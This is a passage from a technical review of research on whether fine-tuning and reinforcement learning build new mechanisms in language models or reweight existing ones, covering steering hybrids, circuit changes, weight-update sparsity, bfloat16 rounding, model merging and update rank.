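Recovery averages about 76 per cent for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for the distilled models, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500; including the third set of problems lowers it to about 8 per cent. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new steps or substantially changes the old ones. Recovery is higher for the larger distilled models, and they attribute this to a larger base model already having more of the teacher's habits.

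The averages exaggerate the contrast because the gaps differ so much in size. On MATH500, the ORZ-0.5B hybrid gained 8.9 points, which was nearly the whole gap, while the R1-Distill-14B hybrid gained 6.1 points, which was 18 per cent of a much larger gap. The comparison at 32 billion weights is the best evidence in the study, because all three reasoning models share a base, Qwen2.5-32B, and score within three points of each other, so the gaps are similar in size. The contrast is still large there. The hybrid for the RL model gained 20.7 points, and the hybrids for the other two gained 5.4 each.

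Among the RL models, recovery on MATH500 tends to fall with size, from 95 per cent for the smallest to 50 and 60 per cent for the two largest. So on harder problems, the hybrid also misses much of what larger models learned from RL.

### Does high recovery mean that nothing new was built?

Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of the hybrid on two of the RL pairs, ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, where the full version recovered about 77 per cent on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. Keeping the right choice but replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models (−28 and −13 per cent). Randomising both left recovery slightly below zero. Steering at random positions gave −8 per cent for the small model and 28 per cent for the large one. The learned vectors, the choice of step and the timing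 all matter, though bad timing hurt the large model less.

These controls do not remove the main worry, that the base model is not working alone. The reasoning model processes every token, and its activations determine which vector the hybrid uses. Suppose the base model is about to write 42 where the reasoning model would write 48. The predictions differ, so the hybrid steers the base model, which may be enough to correct its mistake. The answer would then depend partly on the reasoning model's own arithmetic.

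By a count of bits, a handful of vectors on 5 to 12 per cent of tokens could carry enough information to produce correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues reply that they cannot. Each choice among 15 vectors carries almost four bits, so 60 steered tokens could carry more than 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about ten. A better reply is that each vector has the same direction in every problem, which makes it poorly suited to producing one particular number. On MATH500, the R1-Distill-32B hybrid steered 23 per cent of its tokens and the ORZ-32B hybrid steered 12 per cent. The distilled hybrid had about twice as many chances to pick up hints but recovered much less, so hints alone probably do not explain the RL result.

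Researchers could test this directly, without the reasoning model, by training a small classifier on the base model's activations to predict when to steer and with which vector, then using those predictions to steer the base model as it writes. If recovery stayed high, the base model would already contain the information about when to use each reasoning step, as well as the steps themselves.

Without that test, even perfect recovery would not rule out new machinery, because knowing when to do something can require its own computation. A model that checks its work at the right moments may have learned to detect doubtful steps. If the base model never computed that, the detector is new, even though the base model could already check its work. Because the hybrid takes its timing from the reasoning model, its performance can't show whether RL built the detector.

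### Does low recovery mean that something new was built?

Low recovery is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it could result from poor vectors rather than new mechanisms. Their controls do not help distinguish these explanations, because they ran the controls only on RL pairs. The vectors for distilled models did fit their training targets worse, but both explanations predict that.

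The vectors could fail even if distillation built no new components, for at least two reasons. They are trained to match the reasoning model's next word, so if that model has unusual turns of phrase, the vectors may mostly learn its wording. Distillation may also have slightly adjusted hundreds of existing features, which 15 vectors at one layer could not imitate.

Earlier results give the second possibility some support. The rank-one adapters that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions gave the model hundreds of small detectors, many of which could be new links between old features. The second possibility also fits Ward, Lin and colleagues' finding that a direction already present in Llama-3.1-8B caused backtracking only after distillation. The hybrid for the same pair of models recovered essentially nothing.

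One project trained all the pure RL models and another trained all the distilled ones, so the problems, amount of training and answer length may differ as well as the training signal. A cleaner experiment, based on Li and Liu's argument, would sample many answers from one base model and use only the correct ones for SFT. If the hybrid then recovered as much as it does for RL, the source of the answers, rather than the training method, would explain the difference. QwQ-32B is mild evidence that the source matters, since it was also trained with RL and still looks like a distilled model.

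Studies of attention heads support the same conclusion as the hybrid. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which tracked the heads that enter a model's reasoning circuits during training, found that SFT on reasoning traces brought many additional heads into these circuits. These "emergent heads" were in the middle and late layers, and most stayed to the end of training. In a run of GRPO, a common RL method for reasoning, the number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), says that SFT makes new heads emerge, while GRPO activates far fewer. But calling these heads "new" is generous, because they already existed in the base model, as did the extra heads that Prakash and colleagues found. Some may have learned a new function, and others may perform their old one more strongly.

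Distillation also changes timing, which complicates the division between RL teaching "when" and SFT teaching "how". Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, described each solution as a series of switches between a few internal states. They measured how far the pattern of switching departed from chance in four base models and their reasoning versions, three of which were distilled from R1. The departure was larger after training in all four pairs, rising from 0.39 to 0.61 in the smallest model but only from 0.55 to 0.60 between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RL amplifies structure already in the base model, but this can't be tested on their models because none learned by RL alone.

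### Tasks that the base model fails

Distance from existing abilities is the second condition, and Wang and colleagues' circuit study was designed around it. The base model mostly failed its five tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. To score a connection between two components, they estimated how much the output would change if the signal along it came from an altered prompt, for example one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They extracted a circuit in this way at successive checkpoints during LoRA fine-tuning and computed an average rate of change,

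(1/n) Σ (number of items that changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (number of items in the first circuit),

once for nodes and once for edges. This is the measure on which edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the number of changes shrank as training went on, so the circuit was settling into a stable form.

The difference between the two rates is weaker evidence of rewiring than it looks. A component normally stays in a circuit of this kind as long as one of its edges does. If a component has ten edges and fine-tuning replaces five, half the edges have changed but the node count hasn't. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if the changes were random. The measure also counts an edge twice if it drops below the cut-off at one checkpoint and returns at the next.

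A practical test gives some independent support. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA a higher rank in the layers where the most edges had changed, which improved accuracy by an average of 2.46 per cent over ordinary LoRA of a similar size. The layers with the most edge changes therefore seem to be those where learning the task takes more capacity. The researchers also found that combining the circuits for addition and multiplication approximated the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, so components that fine-tuning builds for one task can evidently be reused in another.

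Unfamiliar facts are a simpler case than arithmetic, because a model cannot work them out from what it already knows. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen and Llama models facts from biomedical and academic databases, such as which drug targets a given gene. The base models could answer at most about 6 per cent of the questions, but after fine-tuning they answered more than 97 per cent. Nearly all of those associations must have come from fine-tuning, so it certainly adds something in this limited sense.

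However, the models often could not use what they had learned. A model might have learned which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, yet fail to name the drug when a single question required both facts. Accuracy on such chained biomedical questions was only 8 to 18 per cent. Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the first item in the question from one layer to another, and accuracy rose to between 32 and 54 per cent. They picked the most effective layers afterwards, so these figures are upper limits. Copying adds no information, so fine-tuning must have stored the new fact where the model's existing reasoning layers could not use it.

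They also followed the process over time. With further training, usable copies of a fact spread to more layers, sometimes including the layers where they were needed. In other cases the spread stopped early because the model already answered the training questions correctly, leaving almost no error to learn from. More training therefore helps build a connection only while the model still needs it to answer the training questions.

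### Learning one missing feature

Experiments on language models rarely show exactly which features existed beforehand. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem avoids this difficulty by specifying them. The input x is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and the correct output is

y = Σ max(0, wᵢ · x), summed over i = 1, …, m + 1.

Each wᵢ is a feature. The first m are the old ones, and u is the direction of the spare unit, which is random at first. The theorem says that there are fixed constants c and C for which the following holds. Suppose the features have length one and are at right angles to each other, m is large enough, d is at least C m² ln(1/δ), and the number of training examples is at least C (d + ln(1/δ)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

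u(t) · wₘ₊₁ ≥ 1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) for every training time t ≥ Cm.

The left-hand side equals 1 when the spare unit points along the missing feature, so the unit converges to that feature and the remaining error shrinks exponentially. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. Here about d are enough, so pretraining lets the model learn a feature that pretraining didn't supply from fewer examples.

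The length of training also matters, because the theorem's guarantee begins only at time Cm. The more features a network already has, the longer the new one may take to form. The theorem requires d to be much larger than m² so that the spare unit starts nearly at right angles to the old features. Otherwise, the unit may get stuck at a wrong solution during training.

Boursier and Flammarion also ran a simulation outside the idealised limit of the proof, with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. When they trained only the output weights, which is pure reweighting, the error on new data levelled off well above what other methods reached. When they trained all weights at the same rate, the network fitted its training data almost perfectly but damaged its old features and did badly on new data. When they trained the hidden weights more slowly, the network learned a new feature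 and left the old ones nearly unchanged, as the theorem describes. Fine-tuning with a single learning rate may therefore build a new feature while disturbing old ones, which would make the new feature harder to identify.

### A procedure installed in a frozen model

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, tried to put a new procedure into a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Shapiro made the middle 12 of its 24 layers run repeatedly and added a small trained "bridge" that mixes the result of each pass with the original input before the next pass. In one version, Shapiro froze all the original weights and trained only the bridge and a rank-16 LoRA on the repeated layers, about 6 million weights in total.

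The task was to follow a chain of rules, such as Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve and Eve passes to Kai. The prompt lists these rules in scrambled order, mixed with others like them, and asks who is three steps from Ben. At first, training graded the model's answer after every pass, and the correct answer was Max after one pass, Eve after two and Kai after three. Later, training graded only the final answer.

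Shapiro tested whether the model had learned a step it can repeat or just a way to reach the answer. The fullest test used a version that also trained the 12 repeated layers. Even with only final answers graded, 625 of 640 intermediate states were correct. When forced to run past the end of a problem, the model moved on to the next name in the chain in 357 of 384 cases and stayed on the answer in one. This is strong evidence that it learned a repeatable step. Shapiro reports the same pattern in the LoRA version.

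After training on chains of up to 8 steps, the LoRA version answered 83.8 per cent of chains of 1 to 14 steps correctly, and the larger version 84.0 per cent. The same model without the loop scored 27.7 per cent when fine-tuned to answer directly and 72.1 per cent when fine-tuned to write out its steps. On chains of 11 to 14 steps, the model that wrote out its steps scored only 2.5 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the LoRA version.

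This experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary fine-tuning because Shapiro changed the architecture as well as the weights. The model without the loop scored poorly, which suggests that the loop was essential. Grading each pass also specified the procedure in detail. The base model may have supplied the hardest part, since pretrained models are good at lookups like finding the name that follows "Ben passes to". Training may mostly have added a way to use the result of one lookup as the input to the next. This lets the model compute something new, because it can now repeat the step for longer than it practised, but many of the features involved may be old. The experiment shows that a low-rank change to frozen weights can help install a general procedure, but not that LoRA would do so in an unmodified model.

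### Long training can change features without building any

Continued fine-tuning can also erode existing representations, as well as build new ones. Luo and colleagues attributed the slow decay of unused grammar rules to random noise, and tested this by changing the training objective so that an unwanted token stopped contributing to the loss once it was sufficiently unlikely. This removed the steady pressure against the old rules and left only the random variation between batches. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

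Their bilingual model, fine-tuned on English alone, recovered its French almost at once if the researchers reintroduced it early, but relearning was much slower once the decay of its representations had begun. The result was similar with English and Turkish, which have less structure in common than English and French. In two larger code models, fine-tuned to prefer particular formatting, a gap between the two timescales appeared only in some cases.

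This limits the reuse view, since the old features may survive a thousand training steps but not a million. But it is little evidence for the construction view, because the features changed through accumulated noise and the fine-tuning data contained no new rule for the model to learn. Researchers who compare a model before and after a very long run should therefore expect some altered features that do nothing for the new task. A change counts as construction only if it contributes to the new behaviour, which researchers can test by removing the change.

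### Measuring how much training had to teach

Some researchers have tried to separate eliciting an ability from teaching one without looking inside the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much usable information a model takes from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

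EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), summed over i = 1, …, n.

If the losses are in bits, so is the EDL. Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of one bit per question, and end up always right, so L is 0. One gets everything right after 3 examples, and its EDL is 3 bits. The other guesses for the first 60, and its EDL is 60 bits. Their accuracy before and after training is identical, but the second needed far more information from the data. Memorising random labels does not count as learning, because the loss on each new label would stay at one bit and L would stay at 1, giving an EDL of 100 − 100 = 0.

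Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to need few examples, because the examples only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. When training teaches an ability with many separate parts, they expect the EDL per example to rise for a while, since the model cannot generalise well until it has seen most of the parts. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model that is just learning the required format also improves rapidly at the start.

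But a low EDL doesn't prove that the ability was already there. The exclusive-or of two features has only four input combinations, so four labelled examples, worth at most four bits, specify it. An efficient learner could build the missing unit from those examples. The EDL also depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate can change it even with the same model and data. Donoway and colleagues describe it as a measure of predictive compression, not of information about representations. It is useful for estimating how much data is needed to bring out an ability, but it is only indirect evidence of what fine-tuning built.

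Li and Liu work with the probabilities of whole answers instead. Let p₀(y | x) be the base model's probability of answering y to prompt x, R the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The best possible outcome of this kind of RL is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. RL multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.2, the right answer's probability rises to about 13 per cent. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 96 per cent. A modest change in the penalty can make an ability seem to appear from nowhere, although the base model produced the same answer before.

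An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so zero is not a useful boundary in practice. Li and Liu therefore propose "accessible support", meaning the behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and computation. They distinguish four kinds of behaviour: those the model produces reliably, those that appear after many attempts, those that depend on a series of unlikely steps that sampling almost never completes, and those the model cannot reach without new information. Elicitation makes the first two kinds more frequent, while creation brings the other two within reach. They concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, so the boundary depends on the budget.

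The usual test is to sample the base model many times and see whether any attempt succeeds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes mixed evidence. In some studies, the base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get enough attempts, but another study found solutions after RL that were absent from the base model.

Li and Liu also call a change in the probabilities of answers "reweighting", but this is different from reweighting features. A model that cannot compute exclusive-or will still guess the right answer about half the time, so every correct answer lies within its accessible support. Training it to be right every time would count as elicitation by their standard, even though the training has to build a new unit. Conversely, a single new connection between two old features could produce an answer that the base model would not have given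 in a million attempts, which would count as creation despite adding hardly any new machinery.

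## Does a small or sparse weight change show that nothing new was built?

A small or sparse weight change is weak evidence that fine-tuning built nothing new. It is a popular argument for reuse because fine-tuning seems unlikely to have built anything if it left most weights unchanged or moved them only slightly. Anyone can also check the numbers on public models without first deciding what counts as a feature. But the numbers depend partly on how computers store weights, and even an accurate count of changed weights gives little information about what those weights now compute.

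### Sparsity and rank

Update sparsity is the share of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged. An update's rank, which LoRA limits in advance, is the number of independent directions in which the update can change a matrix's output. An update can be very sparse without having low rank, or have very low rank without being sparse, although people sometimes treat both as measures of how small an update is.

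A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. An update that changes every weight on the diagonal and no others affects 4,096 of them, so it has a sparsity of 99.98 per cent, yet it has full rank (4,096). A rank-one LoRA update to the same matrix normally changes all 16.8 million weights, so its sparsity is zero.

### How many weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. RL here includes some methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.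 The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. RL updates therefore looked more like the diagonal example than like LoRA.

The researchers then tested whether training only the weights that had changed would work as well. They identified those weights at the end of a run, went back to the starting model, and trained it again on the same data with all other weights frozen. In the run that used an RL method called PRIME, the second model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500, against 69.8 for the first. The two models matched to within 0.00001 on 90.5 per cent of their weights, and to within 0.0001 on all of them. The last figure is weaker evidence of a match, because RL moves weights so little that many may also lie within 0.0001 of their starting values. The experiment is good evidence that training can work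 without changing the frozen weights, but it doesn't show what the trained weights learned to do.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that different runs partly share a structure in the pretrained model, which would fit the reuse view.

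They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with about 7 per cent for DPO on unfamiliar data. This fits Li and Liu's argument that the source of the answers can matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

### Changes too small to store

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. Rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half the gap. Between 0.5 and 1 the gap is 1/256, or about 0.004, so changes smaller than about 0.002 are lost. Around 0.01 the gap is only about 0.00006, which lowers that threshold to about 0.00003.

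Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 and to a weight of 0.01. The first becomes 0.5001, which rounds back to 0.5 when stored. The second rounds to a stored value two steps above its original one. Only the second weight counts as changed, even though both received the same update.

Many training programs keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate instead of being lost. Twenty additions of 0.0001 would then be enough to change the 16-bit value of a weight of 0.5. But RL changes the weights very little at each step. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003 and runs of 400 steps. At that rate, a weight of 0.5 needs about 650 steps in the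 same direction before its 16-bit value changes, while a weight of 0.01 needs about 10.

Miahi and Belilovsky also found that, at each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had nonzero gradients, yet about 99 per cent of the stored 16-bit values stayed the same. This undermines the idea that most weights play no part in RL. Mukherjee and colleagues had described about 70 per cent of the weights in their PRIME run as untouched throughout, but many of those weights may have received changes too small to alter their stored values.

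Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the sparsity a "surface artifact" in *The Path Not Taken*. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Adjacent bfloat16 values are closer together than that for weights smaller than about 0.002, so this test can miss real changes. Zhu and colleagues first replaced it with a tolerance scaled to the size of the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored value is identical. By this test, RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent.

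The measured sparsity of a single model's weight change can depend heavily on the choice of test. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance and found that 77.4 per cent of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by RL on mathematics, had not changed. Zhu and colleagues put the figure at 53.8 per cent. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that SFT on mathematics left 60.4 per cent of the weights in MiniMath unchanged, while RL left only 46.5 per cent unchanged in another model. These two models have different base models, but the rule that RL updates are sparse and SFT updates are dense clearly has exceptions.

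When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared under 32-bit storage, although the models did not perform any better. Storing weights at lower precision can make SFT look sparse too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reports that 77 to 98 per cent of weights never changed in a first round of small fine-tuning runs that kept them only in bfloat16. In later runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Engineers may also choose a different learning rate for each format. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bfloat16 needs a larger learning rate to make up for the changes that rounding suppresses.

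RL usually changes weights less than SFT does. But even when 80 per cent of the stored weights are unchanged after RL, training may have moved nearly all of them, with only a fifth moving far enough, relative to their size, to round to a different stored value. A sparsity of 80 per cent therefore doesn't show that RL acted on only a fifth of the model.

### Why the visible changes fall where they do

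Rounding may be only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same base model but used different data and algorithms. They found that the changed weights formed similar stripes along the rows and columns of the attention matrices. The training software accumulated updates in 32 bits, so they argue that something besides rounding must also concentrate the larger changes in the same places. Their explanation has three stages, which they call gates.

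1. Each RL step keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was before the step. The model learns from its own answers, and the algorithm limits how far their probabilities can move. If the change in behaviour, measured by KL divergence, is at most K, the weight change has a length of at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ measures how strongly behaviour responds to the weights in the least sensitive direction of the update.
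2. The pretrained matrices determine where this small step goes. Each has some directions along which it acts very strongly, and moving those would alter behaviour a great deal, so RL mostly changes the matrix along other directions.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

The best support for the second stage is that RL barely rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices, while SFT rotated them much more. Zhu and colleagues also report that RL tends to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. This is weaker evidence, because principal weights are often large and rounding hides more of the changes to large weights. The pattern became clearer when they excluded small principal weights, but rounding would also cause this.

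They tested the role of the pretrained weights by changing a layer's weights without changing what it computes. In an attention layer, information passes through a value matrix and then an output matrix. Adding a rotation to the value matrix and the reverse rotation to the output matrix changes the individual weights but leaves the layer's output exactly the same.

Zhu and colleagues rotated two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in this way and also shuffled the order of the attention heads in one of them. After RL, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. Shuffling the heads almost guarantees this result, because the comparison then matches one head's weights with another's, but the layer they only rotated is a fairer test. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of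 the pretrained weights steers the updates.

The test also shows a problem with using the positions of changed weights as evidence of reuse. The original and rotated models compute the same function, so they probably learn much the same thing from the same training, yet different weights change. The positions therefore depend on which set of weights a model uses to compute its function, and two runs could learn the same mechanism at different positions or different mechanisms at the same positions.

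Part of the overlap between runs may come from rounding. In every run, small weights are more likely to show a change, so two runs should share more changed positions than expected by chance even if they learn unrelated things. A fairer baseline would be random weights of the same sizes as those that changed. The stripes suggest that the runs share something more, unless the small weights also lie in stripes.

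### The same positions, but different directions

If RL runs found the same existing structure, one might expect to be able to combine their updates. Wu and colleagues tried this by model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models without further training. The simplest method averages the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one pair of RL models and one pair of SFT models, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

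| Model | GSM8K, RL pair | MATH, RL pair | GSM8K, SFT pair | MATH, SFT pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.0 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| First model | 87.3 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 71.5 |
| Second model | 90.8 | 80.1 | 86.2 | 45.5 |
| Average of their weights | 82.4 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 71.9 |

Averaging the RL models produced a model that scored below the base model on both tests. Averaging the SFT pair worked much better, but the MATH score is easy to overrate because one parent had fallen far below the base model and averaging only brought the score back up. The GSM8K gain is more impressive because the averaged model beat both parents.

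Wu and colleagues also found that the two RL updates were almost at right angles in every layer, with a cosine similarity near zero. This is compatible with the finding that RL runs change the same weights, because overlap measures only which weights moved, while cosine similarity also depends on the direction they moved. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1 and another changes them by +1 and −1, the positions match but the cosine similarity is zero.

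The RL pair in the table shows both effects. Training changed 14.3 per cent of the weights in the first model and 23.3 per cent in the second, so about 3.3 per cent would change in both by chance. In fact, 11.5 per cent changed in both, more than three times as many. But 5.6 per cent of all weights moved in opposite directions, almost half of those that changed in both, so the agreements and disagreements in direction roughly cancelled.

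Wu and colleagues infer that independent RL runs find different shortcuts through the model. That would count against a simple version of the reuse view, in which RL always strengthens the same features. However, near-zero similarity between updates is weak evidence for different mechanisms. Suppose each update has a useful part of length 1, identical in both runs, and an unrelated random part of length 5. The cosine similarity is then only about 1/26, or 0.04, even though both runs learned the same thing.

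An experiment by Altaf suggests that a large part of an update can have little to do with what the model learned. Altaf trained a small model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the labels "better" and "worse" swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. But the two updates were the same size, and their strongest directions overlapped almost as much as those from two runs with correct labels (0.27 against 0.28, where 1 means identical). The experiment covers only one small model with fairly weak preference training, but it is a reason not to infer a mechanism from the overall direction of an update.

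Opposing changes also don't fully explain why merging fails. In two smaller RL models, one for mathematics and one for code, only about a tenth of the shared weights moved in opposite directions. Averaging the two models still cut the score on the programming test HumanEval from the code model's 36.6 per cent to 15.2 per cent.

### Full rank, with a few strong directions

The claim that updates have nearly full rank needs similar care. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces, each with an input and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). One way to estimate rank is to count the pieces at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest. Altaf found that, by this count, an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97.3 per cent of the maximum rank. A random matrix had 99.6 per cent, so on this measure the update looks almost like noise.

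A measure called stable rank gives a different result for the same update. It is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest strength. The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the first method counted the weak ones too.

With RL, rounding may produce much of that tail. In the RL stage of the public model OLMo 2 1B, 52 per cent of the weights did not change, and only 3 per cent of the update's directions were stronger than those Altaf found in simulated rounding errors. RL also works well when the update has a low rank from the start. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using rank-16 adapters with 0.5 per cent as many weights as the model. The trained model scored 78.0 per cent on MATH500, against 78.4 per cent for full RL fine-tuning.

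Neither the size nor the rank of an update determines its effect. Altaf took the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B and built a random one with the same singular values in every matrix, changing only the directions. The real update raised the model's GSM8K score from 59.5 to 64.5 per cent, while the random one lowered it to 5.8 per cent. In a comparison of several kinds of training text, Wikipedia articles with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated updates, so a concentrated update does not necessarily indicate a well-defined skill.

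An older argument for reuse measures how few numbers training has to choose. Its usual form fixes a random matrix P and trains only a short list of numbers, z, so that the model's weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ stands for the base weights. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of z that achieves some target, often 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trace the measure to work by Li and colleagues in 2018. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021 and found that a short list was often enough, which helped to inspire LoRA. The 13 numbers with which Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics belong to the same tradition, although SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

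A low intrinsic dimension shows that pretraining left little for fine-tuning to specify, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning only turned existing features up or down. Each number in z changes nearly every weight in the model, and together these changes could alter which inputs a neuron responds to as easily as how strongly it responds.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA often changes the weights in a way that looks more like building something new. Shuttleworth and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They then compared the fine-tuned matrix's top ten singular vectors, ranked by singular value, with all those of the original matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original vector fell below a chosen threshold.

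In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared with LoRA at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics, and full fine-tuning almost never produced them. Higher learning rates produced more of them, as did larger datasets up to a point. With one common setting of LoRA's scaling factor, they appeared at every rank. They grew gradually during training, and their directions changed as they strengthened.

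An intruder dimension is a mixture of the original singular vectors, because those vectors already span the whole output space. A mixture of thousands of directions need not resemble any of them, so the intruder dimension's low similarity to each original vector does not show that it is a new feature.

Strengthening an existing feature can produce an intruder dimension, as defined above. Suppose a matrix multiplies each of 4,096 coordinates by a slightly different number close to 1, so its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. The base model represents legal language as f, an equal mixture of all the axes, and the matrix passes f on at about its original strength. Fine-tuning then makes the matrix multiply f by about 6, without changing what it does to anything at right angles to f. This strengthens an existing feature, but f is now the matrix's strongest singular vector, and its cosine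 similarity to each of the old ones is only 1/64, or about 0.016, so it meets the definition.

Fine-tuning can also build a new feature without creating an intruder dimension, because a weak detector may contribute too little to the matrix to be among its ten strongest pieces.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what intruder dimensions do by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing them to 30 per cent of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent and removed a third of the forgetting, which is the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse. The excess strength of the intruder dimensions therefore seems mostly a harmful side effect, though the new skill may still need them at a lower strength.

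### What a small update can and cannot rule out

Even the sparsest update that Mukherjee and colleagues reported changed enough weights that it could have built new machinery. It changed 4 per cent of a model's roughly 7 billion weights, or about 280 million. A neuron in such a model has roughly 12,000 weights, so this would be enough to rewrite more than 20,000 neurons completely. RL probably did not do this, because it spread its changes over the whole model, but we cannot rule it out from the number of changed weights alone.

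Small individual changes can also add up. Suppose a neuron reads 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and fine-tuning shifts every incoming weight by 0.0001. If each shift has the same sign as its input, the shifts together raise the neuron's total input by about 0.41. That could be enough to activate the neuron on an input pattern that didn't activate it before. On an unrelated pattern, the same shifts would mostly cancel. Fine-tuning could make a neuron respond to a new pattern without changing any weight very much.

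Large, dense updates can also leave a model's features unchanged. The rotation that Zhu and colleagues used changes almost every weight in a layer's value and output matrices. For a random rotation, the difference between the old and new matrices is typically about 1.4 times as large as the original matrix, yet every later layer receives exactly the same activations as before. Fine-tuning would rarely produce such an exact rotation, but Luo and colleagues saw a less extreme version in their small transformers, where the weights kept drifting long after the models' behaviour had settled.

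A small update is therefore better evidence that old features survived than that no new ones formed. If RL barely rotates a matrix's strongest directions, much of what the base model computed with them is probably intact. New features could still form along the weaker directions, where Zhu and colleagues find that RL makes most of its changes. To tell a new detector from an amplified old one, researchers have to examine both its input weights and what activates it.

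Most of the evidence on sparsity comes from RL on large collections of mathematics, code or preference data, so it may not carry over to narrow fine-tuning. Narrow runs also often use LoRA, which largely determines both measures before training starts. Among the full fine-tuning runs, Altaf's runs on Python code alone come closest to training on a narrow dataset, and their updates were dense with 32-bit weights. In one of Altaf's two models, the code update had almost the same stable rank as updates from general instructions or Wikipedia articles, and in the other it was somewhat less concentrated.

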